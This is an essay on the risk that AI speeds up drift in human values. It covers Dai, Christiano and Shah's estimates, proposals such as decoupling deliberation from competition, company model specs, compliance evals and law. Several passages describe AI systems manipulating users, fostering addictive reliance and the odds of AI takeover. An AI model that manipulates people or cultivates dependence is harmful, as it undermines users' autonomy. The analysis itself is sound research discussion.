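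Dai gave the example of a person who might turn out to be a negative utilitarian, someone who cares only about reducing suffering. A negative utilitarian should perhaps spend everything they have on preventing space colonization. By that standard, a year spent on anything else is an irreversible, high-impact mistake. An AI can avoid such mistakes if it is choosing between a few similar accounts of what its principal values. But if it knows very little about what its principal values, almost any action, including waiting, may be disastrous under some account it cannot rule out.

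Shah was less hopeful about defending people against manipulation, because the defending AI would have to be very competent and could not take its time. He considered this problem less urgent because it seemed further away. Dai replied that people should still work on it now, if only to produce persuasive evidence in time to delay advanced AI in case the problem proves very hard.

Even a perfect safeguard protects only those who use it. If people who hold 10% of all influence adopt one and the rest do not, the other 90% of influence is still exposed to drift.

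### People who do not care

Christiano thought the larger obstacle was that, in most practical situations, people "just don't care about averting drift at all" and are not inclined to think about how their preferences change. Someone could try to change this, but would be competing with many other forces.

Dai did not see how this fitted with a loss of only 2%, since most values should be free to drift if most people do nothing to protect them. He suggested that Christiano might think the loss was much larger but mostly unavoidable, or that people who do not care about drift lose nothing when it happens. Christiano's answer was closer to the first explanation. He said that indifference reduces what research can achieve, because few people would use the results, but that it might make advocacy more valuable.

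He did not directly say whether indifferent people lose anything. Under the multiplication model, that depends on what they would think on reflection. A man of 20 may not care about his pension, but he loses something if it disappears, because he would care if he thought about being 70. Similarly, someone who has never thought about value drift might be appalled by a description of who they will become. If they still would not care after careful thought, then $r$, the fraction of their influence's worth that survives, stays at 1, although a moral realist could still call the change a loss. Nobody knows how many people would remain indifferent, and the size of the loss could depend more on this than on any of the five steps.

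Dai also doubted that indifference makes research less useful. If people don't guard their values, AI designers have more influence over how those values develop, so it matters more that designers know how to use it well. People who care a little will protect themselves only if doing so is easy, and research could make it easier. Dai thought it would be easier to persuade a fairly small number of designers to build protective AI than to persuade all their users to ask for it. Christiano agreed that such work was reasonable, but warned that trying to influence other people's values is partly zero-sum.

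A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's 2025 list, disputed the idea that designers would be easier to persuade. The commenter argued that AI companies would refuse even a complete solution to ethics, because a leader who slowed down to use it would face angry investors, lose the job or fall behind competitors. Dai was also very worried about this, but he rejected the commenter's proposal to spread control of AI more widely. He thought ordinary people were probably less concerned about such problems than the heads of AI companies, and harder to persuade to care.

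### The argument from neglect

Dai argued that even if drift was only a tenth as large a risk as AI motivation, an extra researcher might do more good working on drift. He estimated that about 20 people were working full time on AI motivation in 2018 and, as far as he knew, nobody was working full time on value corruption. If effort should be proportional to risk, at least two people should have been.

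A simple model supports this rule. Suppose the benefit of one more researcher is proportional to the size of the problem divided by the number of people already working on it, and that misalignment has a size of 10 and drift a size of 1. With 20 people working on misalignment, one more adds a benefit of $10/20 = 0.5$. With one person working on drift, one more adds $1/1 = 1$, twice as much. Once two people are working on drift, the benefits are equal.

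Christiano accepted the recommendation that about ten people work on motivation for each person working on drift. He said he would be happy to fund work on drift, and that it would be one of his top choices to work on himself if alignment ever seemed unappealing. He might still put two to ten times as much effort per unit of risk into problems that are easier to make progress on.

His agreement makes the original factor of ten harder to interpret. If he had already accounted for how neglected drift was when he called work on it ten times less cost-effective, then under the model drift would be about 200 times less important or less tractable than misalignment, and far fewer people should work on it. He probably hadn't, in which case he and Dai disagreed less about what anyone should do in 2018 than their figures suggest.

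Those headcounts are out of date. Researchers now run large experiments on how chatbots affect opinions and priorities, though these cover only part of the problem. Dai still argues that AI safety needs more philosophers, mainly to explain the problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, because working on the problems directly is very hard. He now also thinks that solving them seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works. He wants the resulting account of how to reflect on values to be convincing enough that everyone ends up agreeing with it. This view somewhat weakens the argument from neglect, because a second or third researcher may add little to a problem that needs a single great insight.

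### Later estimates

In a later exchange with Dai, Shah used numbers he called "very fake" to compare misalignment with the danger that AI could persuade people of almost anything. He thought misalignment was 100 times more likely than persuasion to be an existential problem. He also thought a piece of alignment work was ten times more likely to address the right problem but ten times harder to produce, so he estimated that alignment work was about 100 times more valuable. Dai was surprised, since his own ratio for the two risks was between 1 and 5. He asked whether a 10% risk from misalignment would mean only a 0.1% risk from persuasion, and Shah said that was about right.

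Part of this gap comes from how Shah counted. He blamed a problem for a catastrophe only if solving that problem alone would have prevented it. Suppose there are ten independent problems, each with a 20% chance of being fatal. The chance that a particular one is fatal and the other nine are not is

$$0.2 \times 0.8^9 \approx 2.7\%.$$

The same problem can therefore count as a 20% risk or a 2.7% risk. Shah thought he could probably find between 10 and 300 other dangers as plausible as AI persuasion. He also expected that a society too poorly coordinated to deal with persuasion would probably fail in some other way. He thought this applied less to misalignment, which he saw as more of a technical problem.

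Dai instead suggests in his 2025 list that if AI can go wrong in many separate ways, a short pause in development may achieve surprisingly little, while a long one could leave time to deal with them all. He gives no probabilities for these dangers. His main aim had changed by then. In an earlier post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he argued for making obscure problems understandable, chiefly so that leaders do not build or deploy advanced AI without knowing about them.

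Christiano's estimate of the loss from misalignment changed little at first. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* reports that he expected AI risk to reduce the value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut this to 5%. His 2018 figures imply a loss of about 7% within 20 subjective years.

In *My views on “doom”*, Christiano (2023) gave a wider set of guesses, covering the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

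| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most humans die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| Any of these | 46% |

Value drift belongs mostly in the third row, where Christiano's examples are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. That row's 15% is about two thirds of the risk of takeover, so the gap looks much smaller than the tenfold one of 2018. But he did not say how much of the 15% comes from changed values. If a third did, drift would be a 5% risk, less than a quarter of the risk of takeover. The table also doesn't measure cost-effectiveness. One reader thought these failures would be harder to influence than takeover because they happen later, when a lot of superhuman AI labour is already available.

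Christiano warned readers not to rely on the figures, which he described as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. He wrote in a comment that the world seemed fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover or these other failures, because no outside feedback would correct them. Dai put the total at 80–90% and had expected Christiano's estimate to be closer to 20% than 50%.

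Another writer on AI safety puts the chance that human values will change beyond recognition at roughly 50%, even if people succeed in aligning superintelligence. The writer compares the situation to a self-driving car that steers wherever its own weathervane points, because the AI would do what people want while also changing what they want, and both could drift in any direction. Critics reply that a superintelligence that shared human values would foresee this. It could cure many diseases, set up a system to stop people from building another superintelligence, and then switch itself off. The two sides again disagree about whether an aligned AI should serve what people want at the time or what they would want on reflection.

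Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The new estimate assumes that alignment research makes no further progress. If he is right, human value drift accounts for a larger share of the remaining danger, even if nobody has learned anything new about drift.

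### What could move the numbers

The one-third chance of superhuman AI is the most dated of the 2018 figures, because forecasts of advanced AI have become much shorter. Counting in calendar years for simplicity, Christiano's period ends in 2038. Someone who now thinks superhuman AI is 90% likely by then, and keeps his estimate of a 20% loss, should expect an 18% loss from misalignment over the remaining 12 years, or 1.5% a year, which is about five times his original rate. The expected loss from drift rises in the same proportion, so shorter forecasts make both problems more urgent without changing which is larger.

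Different evidence bears on each of the other judgments:

| Judgment | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|
| Misalignment destroys 20% of the future's value | Tests of whether capable models pursue goals their developers did not intend |
| One generation of drift halves the future's value | Surveys that follow the same people's values for decades, and careful interviews about which changes they regret |
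| AI speeds up drift more than understanding (50%) | Comparisons of AI's progress at persuasion and product design with its progress at philosophy |
| Most people do not care about drift | Offers of free or cheap protection, to see who accepts it |
| Hardly anyone works on drift | A new count of researchers in both fields |

The estimated halving is the hardest of these to test. Surveys can show that values changed, but calculating the percentage of value lost requires choosing one of the disputed standards for judging the change. The comparison of AI's abilities has a similar problem, because it is easier to check whether an AI persuaded someone than whether its philosophy was right.

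People's indifference would be much easier to measure. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, most people who were offered time limits used them, so many accept protection against weak self-control. Researchers could offer something similar for values, such as an assistant that warns users when their answers to a yearly questionnaire begin to shift. If few people wanted it even when it was free, Christiano's pessimism about the returns to research would look justified.

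A commenter on Dai's 2025 list proposed another kind of evidence. For each problem on the list, researchers could record how long they have spent trying to describe a clear path to catastrophe that remains open even if AI is aligned and corrigible. The longer they try without success, the less likely the problem is to be serious. This is a fair test for dangers that should have an identifiable moment of disaster, but it would be less informative about slow drift like Gandhi's.

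## Ways to protect values until long-run goals are settled

In 2021 Christiano proposed decoupling deliberation from competition, so that people could keep competing without the competition determining what they come to want. Deliberation is how people work out, alone and together, what they want in the long run. Competition includes making money, campaigning for office, fighting wars and buying advertisements to win people over. Under competitive pressure, people tend to become the kind of people who can win a fight, adopt ideas because they spread well, and hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. When they deliberate, they can adopt ideas because they believe them, and can wait to trust an AI until they think its judgment is better than their own.

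### Alice, Bob and their AI systems

Christiano explained the proposal with two rivals, Alice and Bob. Even without AI, they could compete now and decide later what they want. But years of competing would change them both, so the contest would partly shape whatever they eventually decided. Aligned AI would let them stay out of it:

1. Each of them hands the competition over to an AI, which makes money, fights if it has to, and keeps its principal safe.
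2. Alice and Bob spend their time thinking, learning and talking, at whatever pace suits them.
3. Once either of them has a clearer idea of what they want, they tell their AI how to use the influence it has gathered.

Eventually the AI systems would be so much better at competing that Alice's own efforts would make almost no difference, so she would give up little by staying out of the contest. If her AI also shielded her from its effects, her conclusions would no longer depend much on how the contest was going.

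A simpler way to protect their thinking would be for Alice and Bob to pause competition until they had settled what they wanted. A truce would not be enough, because either could gain a lasting advantage through ordinary economic growth, so they would have to halt much of that too. Christiano thought a pause was uncertain and distant enough that people would probably need a stopgap, though he didn't dismiss the idea. He described a pause as the special case of decoupling in which deliberation finishes before competition starts.

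Decoupling depends on strategy stealing, because Alice's AI has to keep up for as long as she is thinking. Even a small handicap adds up. Suppose that she and Bob start with equal resources, and that Bob's grow by 6% a year while hers grow by 5%, because her AI spends more on keeping her safe. After 30 years, her share of the total is

$$\frac{1.05^{30}}{1.05^{30} + 1.06^{30}} \approx 43\%.$$

After 300 years it is between 5% and 6%. She may have reached excellent conclusions by then, but she would have little left to apply them to.

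Alignment matters for the same reason. If the most competitive AI systems work for nobody, Alice can keep up only by empowering systems that will later compete with her. In the worst case, society ends up pursuing whatever goals the most capable AI systems tend to have. Christiano wanted to keep the question of what people should do, given their disagreements, separate from the question of which AI design makes the most money.

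One reader asked how decoupling would work once people could settle space, since the fastest ships might carry some people permanently out of contact with the rest. Christiano thought waiting would lose little of the future's value. He estimated the loss at about a billionth per year, or about a millionth over a thousand years. He was much more concerned about destructive technologies that would require strong coordination long before anyone left the solar system.

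He was less sure that ordinary humans would have much time. He had imagined them deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but conceded that this "might just not be realistic". His best guess, which he did not consider very likely, was that people would first quickly reach agreements so that those who moved slowly would not fall far behind. Some would then take years or decades to decide what to do with their share. In that case, decoupling would need an early agreement between rivals, which makes it more like a pause than it first appears.

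### When talking is also competing

Alice and Bob can't leave all the competition to their AI systems, because they need to talk to each other to reconcile conflicting wishes and learn from each other's experience. Contact with other people also helps keep them sane. But every conversation gives Alice a chance to influence Bob by leaving things out, misleading him or playing on his fears, so persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Christiano did not think intent alignment would solve this, and doubted that any clean solution exists.

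Two parties could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they were ready. But they would stop learning from each other while apart, and reuniting could be dangerous because either might have decided to treat the other as an enemy. Christiano suggested that they could show each other details of their history, or join new communities whose origins both trusted. They could also agree not to manipulate each other or race to become smarter, and he thought it might be important to do this early, before suspicion grew.

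The balance of power can also change while the two sides negotiate. At first neither knows who will end up stronger, so each has a selfish reason to promise to treat the loser well. But if their AI systems settle the contest before the negotiations finish, the winner no longer has this reason. Quickly reaching a detailed agreement would avoid this problem, but would rush the thinking that decoupling is supposed to protect.

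Christiano called his possible remedies "pretty weird". Alice and Bob could quickly agree to avoid learning who is winning until they have a fuller agreement. Or they could agree to divide everything later according to an accurate prediction of what they would have settled on if they had never found out. The winner might even simulate the loser so carefully that Alice, if she seemed to have won, could not tell whether she really had or was in a simulation Bob was running to find out how generous she would be. Christiano had no settled answer, but he worried about this problem less than about persuasion.

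He did not expect decoupling to be politically neutral. Limits on advertising would hurt people who can afford a lot of it, and limits on shouting matches would hurt people whose views are most persuasive when shouted. People who only want something from Earth to spread across the universe gain if competition continues to shape values. Anyone with such an advantage has a reason to use it before a rule takes effect.

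### Does good thinking depend on competition?

Decoupling also removes a penalty for thinking badly, because in its ideal form what people own does not depend on how they deliberate. Christiano imagined a woman who never wants to think about what her resources are for, and a community whose habits of reasoning lead it to insane conclusions. Today both would tend to lose influence to people who cared more or saw the world more accurately. But if AI systems protected their shares perfectly, the woman and the community could devote enormous resources to projects that nobody really likes. A careless man would also keep his full share until he eventually built a misaligned AI or drove himself insane.

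Christiano found this scary but still favoured decoupling on balance. A careful person could imitate the discipline of competition by looking for choices that would make them lose in an open contest and asking whether they still endorsed those choices. He feared most people are not that careful. Society might therefore keep some safe kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live, or restrict what people can do with their resources until they reach a reasonable standard of competence.

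Dai went further, suggesting that human deliberation might have got as far as it has only because of competition. Modern standards of evidence and argument came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Dai thought that without that pressure, societies could quickly slide back, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

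Christiano replied that the disagreement was one of degree. The hopeful view is that a few people reason badly and competition weeds them out, while the pessimistic view is that nearly everyone reasons badly and only competition makes progress possible. He saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread, or that societies generally change course only after failing to solve basic practical problems, as someone might argue communist China did. Violence and insecure property also seemed essential to many past cases of backsliding, and a successful decoupling would reduce both.

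Dai thought that bad deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy failures but would not help with most of the hard ones. By his estimates, competition would prevent a loss of about five percentage points by checking bad thinking, so removing it would be better if it would otherwise cause a larger loss by corrupting values. If Dai is right, competition could prevent a much larger loss. Even with his lower estimate, Christiano rated the loss from bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment.

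Dai asked why Christiano expected almost everyone to recover from bad ideas eventually, and described two ways standards of reasoning could drift unintentionally. People use beliefs partly to show which group they belong to, as they do with clothes, so ways of reasoning can change as randomly as fashions. New technology can also disrupt old habits, as he thought cable news and social media had. In the past, groups that happened upon better habits could spread them by outcompeting other groups. If competition no longer affects who holds influence, it is unclear what would stop the drift.

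Competition seems more useful for correcting factual mistakes than mistaken values. An army may lose because it misjudges the range of its guns, but it can be cruel and still win. Removing competition could therefore damage people's understanding of the world without removing any reliable guide to what is good. But factual mistakes can lead people to bad conclusions about what they want, as when someone gives up on a cause because of a conspiracy theory. Aligned AI could correct those mistakes for anyone willing to listen.

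Dai was also unsure what will motivate people to think at all if AI takes over gathering resources. People now think and argue partly to seem intelligent or loyal, which wins them jobs, allies and partners. Once less depends on impressing others, they might become more honest, or they might stop bothering to think.

### Guarding the person or the decision

Other safeguards either protect the principal or reduce the damage a corrupted principal can do.

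| Safeguard | What it protects | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Values, against outside persuasion | Contact that helps people learn | People can think well with little company |
| Cold storage | Life and present values | All thinking stops | Someone trustworthy wakes the sleeper |
| An idealised principal | The final decision | The living person loses the last word | An AI can predict the ideal person's decision |
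| Early learning | A record from before corruption | The AI may overrule genuine growth | The AI learns before people's values go wrong |
| Majority action | Everyone, including the careless | Some personal freedom | Most power lies with people who want protection |

Manipulation seems easier for an AI to learn than defence against it, which makes isolation appealing. An AI trying to change Alice's values can check whether she has accepted the new ones, or has begun doing things that benefit its owner, and adjust its methods until they work. An AI defending her has no such simple test, because it has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. Cutting off all outside contact avoids this problem. But as Dai pointed out, she would have to cut off humans too, since any of them might be repeating what a hostile AI had told them, and this would badly harm her moral development. A large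 community could isolate itself together with less harm, but its members could still lead one another astray.

Cold storage, which Christiano suggested as an emergency defence against threats to human life, would also protect Alice from persuasion. Nobody has yet revived a frozen person, and even if that becomes possible, Alice would make no progress in working out what she wants while frozen. She might wake in a far stranger world and face all at once the distributional shift Dai worries about. She would also depend on whoever decided when to wake her and what to tell her first. Storage makes most sense for a short danger with a clear end.

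An AI could instead answer to an idealised version of its principal. Dai's example was a digital copy of a person living with other people in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, where outsiders could not manipulate them. If Alice were corrupted, she could not redirect her AI, because her idealised self would make the final decision. Christiano also expected that people might one day use an AI that works out what humans would want without consulting living people. But he didn't expect to use one himself until everyone was ready, many years after it became possible.

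This design relies on preferences on reflection, so it also faces the difficulty of choosing where reflection should start. Dai added that even idealised humans may not be perfectly safe, because a pleasant environment doesn't remove the errors people bring to it. He also saw a conflict between making an AI answer to people and making it transparent enough for other AI systems to cooperate with it. Presumably a rival can inspect a goal written into a machine more easily than one that depends on what some human would decide. If so, Alice's AI might get worse terms when it bargains, which would reduce her share of influence.

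In 2018 Dai proposed a hybrid approach to get around the difficulty of simulating idealised people. The AI's final goal would refer to what an idealised group would conclude after reflection. Since the AI could not work this out at first, it would learn from actual people as a substitute. If those people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work directly from its final goal.

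The AI's final goal in the hybrid is the result of further thought rather than a list of present opinions, so the hybrid avoids some of the problems of holding values fixed while circumstances change. But the AI has to tell corruption from growth and learn enough about human values before they go wrong. A commenter on Dai's work pointed out that as people and AI systems become more entangled, it gets harder to work out what values people would have had without AI. This is a good reason to start recording people's values early, even if nobody plans to let an AI act on the record alone.

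The majority can also protect people who take no precautions. If a hostile AI manipulates people, the majority could shut it down, as Shah suggested, or ban certain kinds of persuasion and punish anyone who used them, including humans with aligned AI. If 99 human groups copied the AI's strategy instead, they would only add 99 more manipulators.

Christiano leaned towards restricting binding commitments. He thought the failures he called "easy" would come mainly from people using AI to lock in a bad view, which he considered one of the largest dangers left once people solve alignment. A ban on some irrevocable promises would let a zealot reconsider, so some drift would stay reversible, though the ban would not prevent drift. It would also have blocked the young Russian nobleman's pledge to give his land to the peasants, because a rule against binding one's later self applies to good causes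 too.

A majority needs to act while it still wants protection and has the power to enforce it, and most people's indifference to drift makes this harder. The majority also needs a workable definition of manipulation. Dai thought that in a sane civilization many people would already be studying how to write and enforce agreements to provide this protection, but in 2021 he estimated that almost nobody was. He thought that solving this problem might let people avoid the worst losses from bad deliberation without a full theory of philosophical reasoning.

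### What AI companies promise

No company yet offers a safeguard for long-run values, but some have written rules about how their chatbots may influence users. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document describing how the company wants the model to think and act. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of rules.

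Under the January 2026 constitution, Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that is against a person's real interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who wants to become a better programmer needs a different kind of help. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also caring about whether they have support elsewhere. Claude should also persuade people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic wants it to be careful about nudging them towards its own views.

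This comes close to Christiano's standard, since it looks past what users say they want today. It also bears on Rahman and colleagues' finding that several chatbots moved people's priorities in the same direction. But Claude has to guess what a user would endorse, often from a single conversation. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany identifies a conflict that Anthropic leaves unresolved. The company wants Claude to help build an environment where people can trust what AI tells them, but it also expects some loyalty to Anthropic. Shany asks how that loyalty will affect Claude's answers to researchers who criticize the company.

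OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) committed to not allowing anyone to use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. It also forbade the models to write material meant to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. In one example, a 41-year-old father plans to vote for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him relevant facts and the general case for the other candidate, but not tailor the argument to him. Otherwise, anyone could get a tailored argument by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

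The political rule allows persuasion aimed at a broad audience, so it does little about values that are easier to argue for. It is also specific to politics, while many of the choices that shape a person's values are about family, religion and work.

According to *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec in October 2025 discouraging language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has root authority, so neither users nor developers can override it. A user who has come to want the AI as their only companion can't turn the rule off, much as the nobleman could not revoke his own document.

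OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, who may still be forming their values. These principles are based on teenagers' developmental needs. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle relationships with teenagers.

OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. This addresses the danger that a chatbot learns to be addictive because addiction is profitable. But the company still has to measure benefit, and users tend to give good ratings to some conversations that could distort their judgment.

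OpenAI's rules do much less about the last step of the gap, in which an AI uses saved influence for values that have already changed. OpenAI values people's autonomy, so it prefers that its models follow instructions within fixed limits. It does not want them to pursue the good of humanity on their own, or to decide which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society. In the October 2025 text, models assume by default that users have a weak preference for truth, kindness and human flourishing, but this assumption must never override instructions from a higher authority. Where the fixed limits do not apply, a model built this way would therefore usually follow a user whose values had drifted. The policy is reasonable while chatbots mostly answer questions and carry out tasks, but the risk would grow if people trusted the same systems to hold wealth for decades.

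### Whether the models comply

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short text prompts covering 225 requirements of the Model Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
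| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better than GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec after training the older ones. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it was also the grader and might favour answers like its own. Researchers reduced this risk by writing a rubric for each prompt and checking the rubrics against human judgments. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts do not reflect how often each situation occurs or how much it matters.

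The test is weak evidence about value drift. It has fewer than three prompts per requirement, so it can measure only roughly how models handle reliance or manipulation, and the prompts are simple, everyday requests that do not try to trick the model. A model could also pass every short test and still make its users more dependent over months, since each answer might be harmless on its own.

OpenAI also tests some of these behaviours separately. It announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts made answers that fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less frequent. However, the update concerned people in mental or emotional distress, and someone whose values are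 slowly changing may feel well.

Small features of a model's style can also conflict with the rules. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser-style endings such as "You'll never believe…". The company did not say how the model had picked up the habit, which may not have come from training for engagement. But OpenAI had already published its rule about serving users' benefit, so the written rule did not prevent the habit. The Model Spec also covers only the model, and other parts of a product affect users too. For example, MIT researchers found that memory features can make a model more agreeable.

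### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty in a similarly harmful way. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

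These laws address deliberate manipulation better than gradual drift. Suppose that over five years a companion app makes a man care less about his friends. A regulator would have to identify the technique, show that it changed his decisions, and prove significant harm, even though the man might testify that he was happier. An honest chatbot that slightly shifts millions of people's priorities would probably fall outside the ban.

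American states have focused on children and companion chatbots. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are talking to a machine. An earlier draft also restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using an app, but legislators removed this before the bill passed. In 2024, New York passed a law to stop platforms from showing minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent agrees.

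Laws that require reminders and limits on feeds may help with weak self-control, but they do little about values that have already changed. They also don't stop someone from using AI to make a permanent commitment to a view they adopted last month.
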